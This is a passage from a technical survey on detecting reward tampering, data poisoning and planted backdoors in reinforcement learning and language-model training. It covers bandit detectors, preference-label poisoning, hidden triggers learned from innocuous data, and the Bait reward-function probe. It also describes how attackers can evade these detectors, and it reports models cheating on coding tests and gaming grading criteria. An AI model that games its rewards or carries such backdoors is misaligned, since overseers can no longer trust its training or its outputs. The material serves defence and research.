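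The proportion also depends on how far-sighted the agent is. The paper's formula contains the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at γ = 0.4 and almost 4 million at γ = 0.99. This probably overstates the difference, because the derivation doesn't account for how state values can differ more when γ is high, which makes the attacker's mistakes easier to notice. But the simulation used only γ = 0.4, which makes the agent much more short-sighted than those in most applications.

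Two of the paper's other conclusions are weaker than they look. It states that no detection method can do better than this proportional growth, but the proof assumes the condition on Φmin, which is specific to this method. The trials measured only how often the agent detected attacks, so the only evidence on false alarms is a single clean run.

The simulation also illustrates the problem with Φmin. The paper describes the two end positions as absorbing, meaning that the walk can't leave them. If so, an attacker who has seen each action taken once at those positions can imitate them perfectly, and Φmin can be zero in the experiment meant to confirm the condition.

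### Finding the agent's own error

The operator can't measure ε directly without knowing the correct values. Rani and Franceschetti suggest overestimating it with bootstrap methods, which repeat a calculation on resampled data. Overestimating ε prevents false alarms, but drift must then be larger to be detected.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows why ε cannot be reliably estimated from the size of the deviations during clean operation. If every value is too high by 1, the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation nearly cancel, and at γ = 0.99 the average deviation is only 0.01. If the average deviation at each state-action pair has magnitude 1, the average value error could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If the data omit some states, the deviations can be zero at every recorded step while the values are wrong by any amount.

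The operator can avoid ε by recording each pair's average deviation during a clean period and then looking for changes from that baseline. With a frozen Q-function, the agent's own error contributes equally to both averages, so subtracting one from the other removes it. For dropped rewards, the difference is exactly qr. There is no minimum like the 5.6% above, so the operator only needs enough visits to distinguish qr from noise. But if the attacker was already active during the baseline period, the baseline will include the attack.

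### Agents with neural networks

A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it can't average its deviations separately for each state. A neural network also doesn't normally come with a limit on its error in every state. *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* (Rani, 2023) extended the method to linear systems with random disturbances, with a similar condition for detection. The 2026 paper lists deep networks as future work, and there seems to be no published extension to them.

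The closest counterpart is *DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues, 2023), a detector for radio networks in which moving devices relay each other's packets. It monitors a learned policy that decides where each device sends its packets. The device earns a reward when the receiver acknowledges a packet and a penalty when it doesn't. A second neural network predicts the value of each situation, so every device can calculate its own temporal-difference errors.

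*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that standard CUSUM needs the likelihood of each observation before and after a change, which a model-free agent usually can't supply. Yahja and colleagues replace those likelihoods with a comparison to a stored set of errors from clean operation. For each new error, the detector finds the share p of clean errors that were at least as unusual, and adds ln(α/p) to the CUSUM score. With α = 0.05, an error with p = 0.01 adds ln 5 ≈ 1.6, while one with p = 0.5 subtracts 2.3. The effect of an isolated outlier therefore soon fades, but a persistent change pushes the score over the alarm limit. The clean errors don't have to be close to zero, so the detector needs no value for ε.

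In one test of suppressed feedback, a jammer near the sending device kept it from receiving acknowledgements, and the temporal-difference errors shifted persistently. The paper reports that the detector was effective. But it also raised alarms with no jammer present when the network was enlarged from the 12 devices used in training to 50, so an operator would still need a second check to tell an attack from network growth.

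Other methods predict more than a value. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) trains a network to predict the robot's next several states and rewards, and raises an alarm when the prediction errors pass a threshold. These errors could reveal false states that have the same value as the true ones. In *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent learns how much reward it should have collected by the time it reaches a state, and treats an unlikely total as an anomaly. A robot could then notice that it had reached the end of its route with too little reward, even if no single step looked unusual.

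Neither method is designed for an attacker who has studied the system. The prediction network learns what normally follows each command, and a patient attacker can learn the same thing by watching. If the attacker imitates normal feedback as accurately as the network predicts it, the prediction errors will look normal.

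## Can a learner tell that its rewards have been changed?

An agent that compares its rewards with its own predictions, as in Rani and Franceschetti's method, must first learn those predictions from clean feedback. An agent under attack from the start has no clean feedback to learn from, so it must judge from the rewards alone whether somebody is changing what it learns.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in the *multi-armed bandit*, the simplest form of reinforcement learning. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown average reward, and receives a noisy reward for its choice. It has no states, such as rooms or stages, to keep track of. For example, a website might try out ten headlines and count clicks.

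### Why poisoning leaves a trace

UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, scores each option by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for rarely tried options, then picks the option with the highest score. Over T picks, it chooses each option other than the best only about log T times, so it soon picks the best one almost every time.

An attacker who wants the learner to settle on an inferior option, the target, can leave the target's rewards alone and lower all the others. Once the learner prefers the target, the attacker has little left to do. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved that the number of changed rewards need only grow in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds. They also proved that UCB1 withstands any attack whose total size grows more slowly than log T.

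The tampering rate can therefore be tiny. If the attacker changes 50 rewards in 10,000 picks, the rate is 0.5%, but those 50 may be nearly all the rewards that the other options produced. As with missing reports, the detector should examine each option separately.

Crude attacks also leave a jump in the rewards. Suppose the target pays 3 on average, and another option's first, unaltered reward was 5. To bring that option's average below 3 at its second pick, the attacker must cut the second reward to less than 1. Later rewards only have to stay at about 3. If the noise is small, a sequence such as 5, 0.9, 3, 3 is unlikely to come from a single distribution.

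### The homogeneity test

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, built a detector on this idea. They adapted a test of homogeneity, a type of test that hydrologists have used to check whether rainfall records are consistent over time. After an option's n-th reward, the learner calculates the average of its rewards so far and draws an interval around it that extends a distance β to each side:

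β(n, δ) = √[ (2σ²/n) · ln(π²Nn² / (3δ)) ].

Here N is the number of options, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. The learner raises an alarm when no point lies in all the intervals drawn so far for one option.

Without an attack, the option has one true average, and each interval is likely to contain it. The chance that the n-th interval misses it is at most 6δ/(π²Nn²). Because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6, these chances add up to at most δ/N over all n, and to at most δ over all N options. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the learner runs. This guarantee requires each interval to be wider than a single check would need.

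With two options, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 1.38 after 10 picks of an option and 0.53 after 100. If the first 10 rewards average 5, the interval after 10 picks runs from 3.62 to 6.38. The interval after 100 picks lies entirely below that one if the average of all 100 rewards is less than 3.62 − 0.53 = 3.09. Since that average includes the first 10 rewards, this happens when the next 90 average less than about 2.9.

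An attacker could therefore lower those 90 rewards by 2 and still pass the check at pick 100. The table shows what happens if the attacker leaves the early rewards unchanged and lowers every later one by the same amount. It leaves out the effect of noise on the averages.

| Clean rewards before the attack | Smallest cut the test can ever detect | Altered rewards needed to detect a cut of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
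| 1 | 3.12 | Never detected |
| 10 | 1.38 | About 120 |
| 100 | 0.53 | About 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | About 230 |

A longer record of unaltered rewards makes smaller reward cuts detectable because the early intervals are narrower. But it also dilutes the altered rewards in the running average, so the alarm can come later.

### Experiments and the first reward

Wang and colleagues simulated bandits with 10 options over 10,000 picks and with 30 options over 20,000 picks, repeating each experiment 20 times. Their attacker used a method from Jun and colleagues (2018). With UCB1, the test usually detected the attack soon after the learner had tried every option once. They also tested ε-greedy, an algorithm that sometimes picks an option at random and otherwise picks the one with the best average. Detection times varied more with ε-greedy because the attacker started with smaller cuts.

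These conditions favoured the detector. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the true averages of the options varied with a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker often had to cut rewards by many times the noise. With 10 options, a drop of a little over 0.36 after one clean reward was enough for eventual detection. Rewards such as clicks are much noisier relative to the differences between options. The learner also has to know σ, and a genuine change in an option, such as a headline going out of date, can trigger the detector just as an attack can.

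Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to evade their own test. For most options, the attacker chooses one reduction and applies it to every reward from the first pick onwards. The altered rewards still look like draws from a single, lower distribution, and are no more likely to raise an alarm than unaltered rewards.

The option that the learner picks first is the exception. When its first reward arrives, the attacker has seen no other rewards and can't tell how far to lower it, so this attack doesn't change that reward. Afterwards, the attacker can't push the option's long-run average more than β(1) below that reward without raising an alarm.

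In the two-option example, β(1) is 3.12. If the first reward is 5, the attacker can lower the first option's average only to 1.88. That is enough if the target's average reward is 3, but if it is 1, the learner will keep preferring the first option and the attack fails. Simulations confirmed this, with the attack working when the gap between the first reward and the target's average was 20% smaller than β(1) and failing when it was 20% larger.

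This protection works only if the attacker doesn't know the range of the rewards. Wang and colleagues assume that an option's average reward can be any number, so no fixed cut to the first reward is sure to be large enough. An attacker who knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 can change the first one to 0. Rangi and colleagues describe an attack that replaces every reward with 0 from the start, except those from the attacker's target option. The homogeneity test can't detect this attack because the zeros never change. An operator might still notice that the zeros contain no noise, but the attacker can avoid this by subtracting an amount from each reward instead.

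The protection also depends on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues built an artificial learner that follows special rules when it receives particular reward values. An attacker who knows those values can steer it to any option while almost never raising an alarm.

The homogeneity test detects only changes in the rewards, so it misses manipulation that is constant from the first reward onwards. Only outside evidence can reveal such manipulation, as with the robot that always received 0.2 for a delivery.

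Some attackers have to change the rewards partway through. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a trap in which an option gives high rewards until the learner favours it, then lower ones. A change detector can flag the drop if it is large enough. Other attackers leave genuine rewards alone and add fake ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) studies this kind of attack and finds that even a few fake interactions can mislead a learner. The paper does not model the risk of detection and proposes auditing each option as future work.

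### Rewards that vary within an episode

A robot's reward for the same action depends on where it is and what it has already done. *DARLING* uses a separate detector for each state and action, which is practical only for small tasks. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) instead compares rewards from the same time step in different episodes. Its test works without the robot's state but requires a trained agent whose policy no longer changes.

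In 10,000 episodes of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 1,000 steps per episode, rewards were much noisier at some steps than at others, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were correlated. If the runner stumbles and stays slow, that one stumble lowers hundreds of rewards. A test that treated those rewards as independent would greatly overestimate the evidence for an attack.

Greenberg and Mannor's test uses a set of trusted episodes to estimate the average reward at each step and the *covariance matrix* Σ, which records how noisy each step is and how strongly every pair of steps varies together. It then adds up the new rewards with the weights

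W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹,

where 1 is a column of ones. If the weighted sum is unusually low, it raises an alarm. For normally distributed rewards, they proved that no other test with the same false alarm rate is better at detecting an equal drop at every step.

For example, suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an attacker lowers both by 1. Their plain sum falls by 2, but its noise has a standard deviation of about 10. The test weights the rewards by 1 and 0.01, so the weighted sum falls by 1.01 and its noise has a standard deviation of about 1. The drop is five times larger relative to the noise, so the operator needs only about one twenty-fifth as many episodes to detect it.

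To set the alarm threshold, the method draws whole episodes at random from the trusted set and strings them together, which preserves the correlations within each episode. It runs the test on many of these sequences and picks the threshold that only 5% of them cross. In the experiments, actual false alarm rates were close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. At that rate, an operator would get a false alarm about every 600 to 1,000 episodes and would probably want a stricter threshold.

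The experiments covered a simulated walking person, a pendulum that the agent must keep upright, and HalfCheetah. Some of the changes affected the physics, such as gravity or mass. The change most relevant to reward tampering was an increase in the *control cost*, the penalty for using the motors, because it changed the rewards without changing how the machine moved. The new tests detected this change every time, usually within a few episodes. CUSUM, Hotelling's test (a standard method for multiple variables), and a test of the plain average all performed very poorly. The test of the plain average missed the change in the pendulum task even when the control cost was three times its normal level.

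In some HalfCheetah scenarios, these simpler tests did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added mostly noise.

The weights can also make the test miss changes. When the experimenters lengthened the pendulum's pole, some rewards fell, but rewards at the steps with the largest weights rose slightly, and the basic version of the test failed. An attacker who knew the weights could try to evade the test by lowering rewards only at noisy steps. In the two-reward example, cutting the noisier reward by 1 lowers the weighted sum by only 0.01. Greenberg and Mannor got reasonable results in every scenario by running their test alongside the simpler ones, though this was slightly slower.

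A robot that is still learning can't use this test on its own rewards, because they change as it improves. The operator could periodically run a frozen copy of an earlier policy and test the rewards it receives.

Recent detectors for reward tampering have less evidence behind them. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested one on agents that interfere with their own rewards, rather than on outside attackers. The detector summarises an episode's rewards in ten numbers, including their average, trend and largest jump, and uses a general-purpose anomaly detector called an isolation forest to find unusual combinations of these numbers. Its precision was 72% and its recall 75%, the lowest of the six detectors in the study.

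Even these figures are doubtful, because a precision of 72% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and by the paper's percentages, at most about 47 of them belonged to tampering and two other categories combined. The detector's threshold should flag about a tenth of all episodes, or about 216, so at least three quarters of the flagged episodes would be false alarms.

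Tampering can also depend on how well the agent is doing. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, the attacker reverses or shrinks rewards only while the agent performs well. A reversed reward may stand out, but a shrunken one can look like an ordinary reward for a mediocre action.

### Checking a sample of rewards

An operator can check directly whether a reward is genuine if they have a trusted source, such as an encrypted channel, a second sensor or a person who inspects the result. Checking every reward this way is usually too slow or expensive, so the operator has to decide how many to check and which ones.

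If the trusted source is never wrong, a single mismatch proves that something has changed the reward. If an attacker alters 0.5% of rewards, as in the bandit example, the operator would need about 600 random checks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. But if the altered rewards make up nearly all the rewards from the options that the learner has stopped picking, one or two checks of those options would probably be enough.

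A learner can also use trusted rewards to make an attack harmless without detecting it. Rangi and colleagues describe a learner that makes T picks in total and takes every reward from the trusted source until it has identified the best option with an error probability of 1/T. It then picks that option for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so later tampering can't affect its choices. The number of trusted rewards it needs grows in proportion to (log T)/Δ², where Δ is the difference in average reward between the best option and another. For a million picks and a difference of 0.2, this is about 345 times a constant, and halving the difference quadruples it. They also prove that no learner can fully recover from every attack with substantially fewer than log T trusted rewards.

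A fixed number of checks is not always enough. With B checks and K options, a learner can't reliably separate options whose average rewards differ by less than about √(K/B). If the attacker can change any number of unchecked rewards, the learner may lose that difference on every pick. With two options and 200 checks, it could lose about 0.1 per pick, up to a constant factor. Rangi and colleagues give an algorithm that limits the damage when the attacker's changes are also limited, but it applies to attackers who must commit to their changes before they see what the learner picks. They left the extension to full reinforcement learning for future work.

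Defences that tolerate false rewards can depend on trusted measurements too. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* describes agents trained against an attacker who corrupts a set share of rewards. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender adjust the settings of a robust method by trial and error while the attacker adapts. But after each round the defender learns how well its policy scored under the true rewards, so an attacker who could falsify that score would also mislead the defence.

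### Which rewards to check

The best recent experiments on choosing what to check come from language-model training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing a quick test. The model had learned to cheat by supplying its own test, so the false rewards came from the learner, not an outsider. A full set of tests could expose the cheating, but the operator could run it on only 33% of the answers that passed the quick test.

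The model answered each problem 16 times, and the training method, GRPO, reinforced answers in proportion to how far they scored above the average for their group of 16. Cheating was therefore reinforced most when few other answers passed. Under the paper's formula, a lone passing answer gets a reinforcement of 3.75, while each passing answer in a group with 12 passes gets 0.56. Li and colleagues checked the groups with the fewest passes first and compared this with random checks. About 24% of answers involved cheating at the start of each run.

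| Order of checks | Share of cheating answers late in training |
| --- | --- |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |

The targeted checks worked in all three runs. They needed about half as many full tests because the budget was a share of passing answers, and fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped.

The reward for a caught cheat mattered as much as the choice of checks. In the runs above, a pass earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. When a caught cheat earned 0.5 instead, targeted checks were no better than random ones. In that case, if all the passing answers in a group were caught cheats, every answer in the group scored 0.5, so training did not push the model away from cheating.

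An outside attacker who knew the rule could alter rewards in groups with many passes, which the operator checks last. But each false reward there would affect the model less, so the attacker would need more of them.

Trusted checks give a learner information that it can't get from more of its ordinary rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that feedback from a faulty checker is consistent with several rules for which answers are correct, so a learner can't use that feedback alone to suppress false passes without losing correct answers. Each trusted check of an answer eliminates the rules that contradict its result.

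The trusted source and the ordinary channel will sometimes disagree by accident, so the operator also needs a test for a raised rate of mismatches. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test for safety failures that would also work here. It calculates a likelihood ratio for each of many possible raised rates and raises an alarm if the average of these ratios reaches 1/α. The probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most α, even if the mismatches aren't independent, as long as the chance of an accidental mismatch never exceeds the assumed normal rate.

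If that rate is 2% and α is 0.01, the alarm requires about 42 mismatches after 1,000 checks, compared with the 20 expected by accident. A careful attacker could therefore roughly double the number of mismatches among the checked rewards without being noticed.

### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

An attacker can teach some target behaviours only by changing the rewards a lot, whether or not anyone is checking for tampering. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when this is the case for *linear Markov decision processes*, in which the reward for an action is a weighted sum of known features of the situation and the action. They count the total change as small if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

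Their test looks for a false set of weights that meets three conditions:

- In every state that the attacker's target policy visits, the target action has a higher Q-value than any other action, by some margin.
- The rewards for the target actions stay the same, so the attacker pays nothing once the learner obeys.
- The weights stay within a fixed size limit.

An optimisation program finds the largest possible margin. If the margin is positive, an attacker can succeed with little tampering against any learner whose average loss per episode shrinks to zero. If it is zero or negative, the attacker has to keep tampering throughout training, even against a standard algorithm with no special defences.

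Suppose a robot can drive at speed 1, 2 or 3, and represents its reward as a constant plus a multiple of its speed. The true rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. To teach the robot to drive slowly, an attacker can leave the reward for speed 1 at 0.2 and change the others to 0.1 and 0. These rewards still lie on a straight line, and speed 1 is now best. But the attacker can't make the robot learn that speed 2 is the single best choice, because a straight line can't be highest only in the middle. If the robot kept a separate value for each speed, the attacker could do this by lowering the other two rewards.

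Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the program on HalfCheetah, a pendulum and a car that must climb a hill. The attacker tried to make HalfCheetah run backwards, hold the pendulum sideways and send the car up the opposite hill. These tasks aren't linear, so they first trained a neural network to find features that made the tasks approximately linear. They collected 100 environments for each of the two predictions.

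| Task | Attack succeeded where the program predicted success | Attack failed where the program predicted failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Hill-climbing car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but the attack still reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the cases where it was predicted to fail, so an operator shouldn't treat such a prediction as a guarantee. The result also depends on the features the network learned as much as on the task, so the same task could come out as vulnerable in one run and resistant in another. A task that resists an attack aimed at one target policy may be vulnerable to an attack aimed at another, or to an attacker who only wants the agent to perform badly.

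When to check rewards also depends on how the learner responds to the attack. In the vulnerable HalfCheetah environments, the attacker changed rewards less and less as the learner took up the behavior the attacker wanted, so an operator who started checking late in training would have found few altered rewards. In the resistant environments, the changes continued to the end of training, so checks at any stage could have found them.

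## How are poisoned training data and planted triggers found?

A test for changes in the rewards needs clean earlier rewards for comparison. The learner has none if the interference was already in the data when the operator received it, or if somebody wrote it into the reward function. If the attacker has planted a backdoor, the agent may also behave well in every test that doesn't include the trigger.

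Suppose the operator buys a million recorded steps from another company and trains the delivery robot on them. In a thousand of these steps, the cabinet has a yellow sticker on it, the recorded action is "let go of the object", and the reward is high. The trained robot delivers objects normally but drops them whenever it sees such a sticker. Test runs in a building without stickers won't show anything wrong.

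### Checks on recorded steps

In 2024, Gong and colleagues published BAFFLE, the first backdoor planted in stored data for reinforcement learning. According to *UBA-ORL* (2026), BAFFLE's poisoned records contain a marker in part of the observation, an action copied from a badly performing agent, and a reward near the top of the dataset's normal range.

The reward is the easiest of these to check if the operator has the written reward rule and the records contain enough information to apply it.

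Without the rule, the operator can only compare the records with one another. A search for extreme rewards won't help much. If the attacker picks a value that 5% of genuine rewards reach, the thousand false rewards are hidden among about 50,000 genuine ones. A search for unusual actions also finds many genuine records, because agents make mistakes while they learn. If 1% of the genuine records contain mistakes, they outnumber the poisoned records by ten to one. But these mistakes seldom earn high rewards, so the operator should first inspect records that combine an unusual action with a high reward.

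The operator can also group records by the features they show. If a feature has nothing to do with reward, the probability that ten independent records showing it all have rewards in the top 5% is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. This test would flag the sticker if it was among the features tested, but it would also flag the delivery shelf, which appears next to high rewards for a good reason. Somebody has to decide which flagged features have a good reason to appear with high rewards.

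These checks need only the data, though a trusted set of records would make them stronger. The checks matter because operators often know little about where their records came from. *CS-GBA* (2026) notes that stored datasets often combine material from crowdsourcing or third parties. It also presents a backdoor attack that gets past the safeguards cautious learning algorithms use to avoid unfamiliar actions, so those safeguards can't replace inspecting the data.

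### Preference labels

Many language models learn from stored human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, which is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). An attacker can add false comparisons or swap the labels "preferred" and "rejected" in existing ones.

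The number of false labels an attacker needs depends on the aim. *SAFER* (2025) cites one attack that planted a backdoor with 0.5% poisoned comparisons and another that manipulated models by swapping 0.3% of labels. A backdoor that works on any prompt is harder to plant. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports Rando and Tramèr's finding that less than about 5% was not enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical result that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them.

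Random errors do much less damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this by swapping labels at random in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a smaller reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For a larger model, it took 33%. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, did not track this loss, so an operator who monitors only accuracy could miss serious corruption.

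An attacker's labels are hard to pick out because so many honest labels are noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, or about 125,000. An attacker who swapped 0.3% of the labels would change about 965. Even if a detector flagged every noisy or swapped label and nothing else, fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged labels would come from the attacker.

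*RE-PO* uses a consistency check to estimate how likely each label is to be right, then gives doubtful labels less weight in training. In an example from the 2025 paper, a prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The answer labeled as preferred began with the right number but continued with pages of irrelevant and partly false text. The method gave this label a confidence of 0.037. This protects the model from a bad label whatever its origin, but the operator still doesn't know whether a tired annotator or an attacker was responsible.

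To look for poisoning, the operator could check whether the doubtful labels share an annotator, a topic or a phrase. A cluster isn't proof of an attack, because ambiguous prompts also produce more disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels drift over time. Comparisons whose correct answer is already known could also expose a dishonest annotator, unless the annotator recognises them as tests. If somebody changes labels after collection, checking them against a signed copy of the originals will show which ones changed.

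*SAFER* notes that most studies demonstrate attacks rather than ways to detect them. Its method cleans the data by examining interpretable features inside the reward model, so the defender needs access to that model. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), earlier methods for making training on stored preferences robust addressed random noise or changes in the kind of data, not deliberately swapped preference labels.

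### Data that are harmless alone

Developers also screen training data with classifiers that look for harmful content. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) improves on this by predicting what a model will learn from a dataset and using the prediction to guide the filter. On UltraChat, a set of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, this method reduced misaligned behaviour in all four models tested at least as much as an ordinary classifier. But Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

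One reason is that the effect of a record can depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written these lists in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

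This happened because the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists. Training can link German to either, but linking it to the task takes a smaller adjustment. That link doesn't show in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation for that influence.

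Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

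The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues also cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean data.

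The same effect appeared with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, 15.7% of answers were misaligned under that prompt, but only 4.5% were under an ordinary prompt. A developer who trained a model on the suspect data alone, or tested the final model only with ordinary prompts, would have found almost nothing.

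Developers should therefore test suspect data as part of the mixture they plan to use, which requires control of the training pipeline. They could also remove features that identify a source, such as a template or a name. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, but they haven't tested whether this defends against an unknown trigger. They fine-tuned language models on written examples, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be in reinforcement learning.

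Content filtering can't catch number lists like these. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that a related kind of poisoning survived both filtering and complete paraphrasing.

### Probing a reward function

Some companies offer reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and a reward function, and the provider's model produces answers and learns from the rewards. A customer can destroy the model's safety training by rewarding harmful answers. The provider can't inspect the reward function, which runs on the customer's side.

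Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, propose testing the reward function with answers that it ought to score badly. The provider first trains a separate model to give harmful answers. During the customer's training run, the provider's model writes a group of 24 answers to each task, and the provider secretly replaces six of them with answers from the harmful model. When the rewards come back, the provider calculates

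reward divergence = average reward of the planted answers − average reward of the others.

If the planted answers average a reward of 8 and the model's own answers average 1, the divergence is 7, and the reward function evidently rewards harm. On an ordinary task, the planted answers should usually receive lower rewards than the model's own, making the divergence negative. If the divergence is zero or positive, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so that training pushes the model away from the answers the customer wanted. The provider leaves the planted answers out of training.

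Huang and colleagues mixed harmful prompts into three ordinary tasks, so that 20% of all prompts were harmful. Another language model scored how harmful the trained model's answers were.

| Ordinary task | Harmfulness without Bait | Harmfulness with Bait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EZPoints, an arithmetic game | 28.6 | 6.8 |
| AlfWorld, household tasks described in text | 59.4 | 14.5 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 61.1 | 22.0 |

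On EZPoints, Bait kept the model as safe as it was before training, with a score of about 6.8 both times. The protection was weaker in the other two tasks and varied a lot between runs. Bait had little effect on how well the models learned the ordinary tasks. It added about 4% to training time and 47% to memory use, because the provider has to run a second model.

Bait missed fewer than 10% of harmful groups throughout training, and about 5% on average. False alarms were much more common, starting at about 75% of harmless groups and falling as training went on. At first the model failed nearly every ordinary task, so its own answers and the planted ones all scored 0, and the method counts a tie as an alarm. These alarms did no harm, because reversing the sign of 24 zeros changes nothing. But a provider would have to disregard such groups and look for a persistent preference before accusing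 a customer.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the miss rate,

2 · exp(−m·β² / (2C²)),

where m is the number of planted answers or of other answers, whichever is smaller, β is the expected divergence, and C is the highest possible reward. With six planted answers and a divergence of 7 on a ten-point scale, this gives 46%. The measured 5% is therefore much better evidence for the method than the guarantee.

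An attacker who knew how Bait works raised the miss rate to about 30%, but the model didn't become more harmful. The attacker couldn't reliably tell the planted answers from the model's own, and trying to hide the reward function's preference also spoiled the training signal the attacker needed. With only one planted answer per group, the same attacker raised the harmfulness score from about 6 to 14, so the number of planted answers matters. Huang and colleagues tested one such attack and left others for future work.

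Using bait requires control over both answer generation and training, which the provider has but an ordinary customer doesn't. Bait also detects only the kinds of harm that the planted answers represent. The delivery robot's operator could similarly insert recordings of dropped objects among real deliveries and check that they receive less reward. That would expose a reward function that rewards dropping objects, but not one that rewards leaving doors unlocked.

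### Searching a finished agent for its trigger

A buyer who downloads a trained agent may have neither the data nor the reward function. Ordinary testing is unlikely to activate a well-chosen trigger. In a competitive game, for example, the trigger may be a sequence of the opponent's moves. If the opponent has six possible moves, a ten-move trigger is one of about 60 million sequences. A thousand test games of 200 random moves each would have about a 0.3% chance of containing it.

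*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) makes the search more efficient with Monte Carlo tree search. It looks for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent do badly in a simulator. It tries some moves at random, estimates how much reward the agent loses after each, and concentrates on variations of the most damaging ones. It then replays the best candidates to check that they work reliably. For triggers in images, it searches over small patches instead.

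The method needs a simulator and permission to query the agent, but no training data or access to the agent's internals. It found triggers in over 99% of attempts in a contest between simulated humanoid runners. In a wireless-network task with well-hidden triggers, it raised the success rate by more than 61 percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers.

The search may also find weaknesses that nobody planted, because even a clean agent loses to some sequences of moves. To control for false alarms, Chen and colleagues ran the backdoored agent without its trigger. This confirms that the trigger causes the failure, but it doesn't show how often the search would find an apparent trigger in a clean agent. Whether a weakness was planted may not matter much to a buyer, since a sequence of moves that reliably makes the agent fall over is a good reason not to use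 it.

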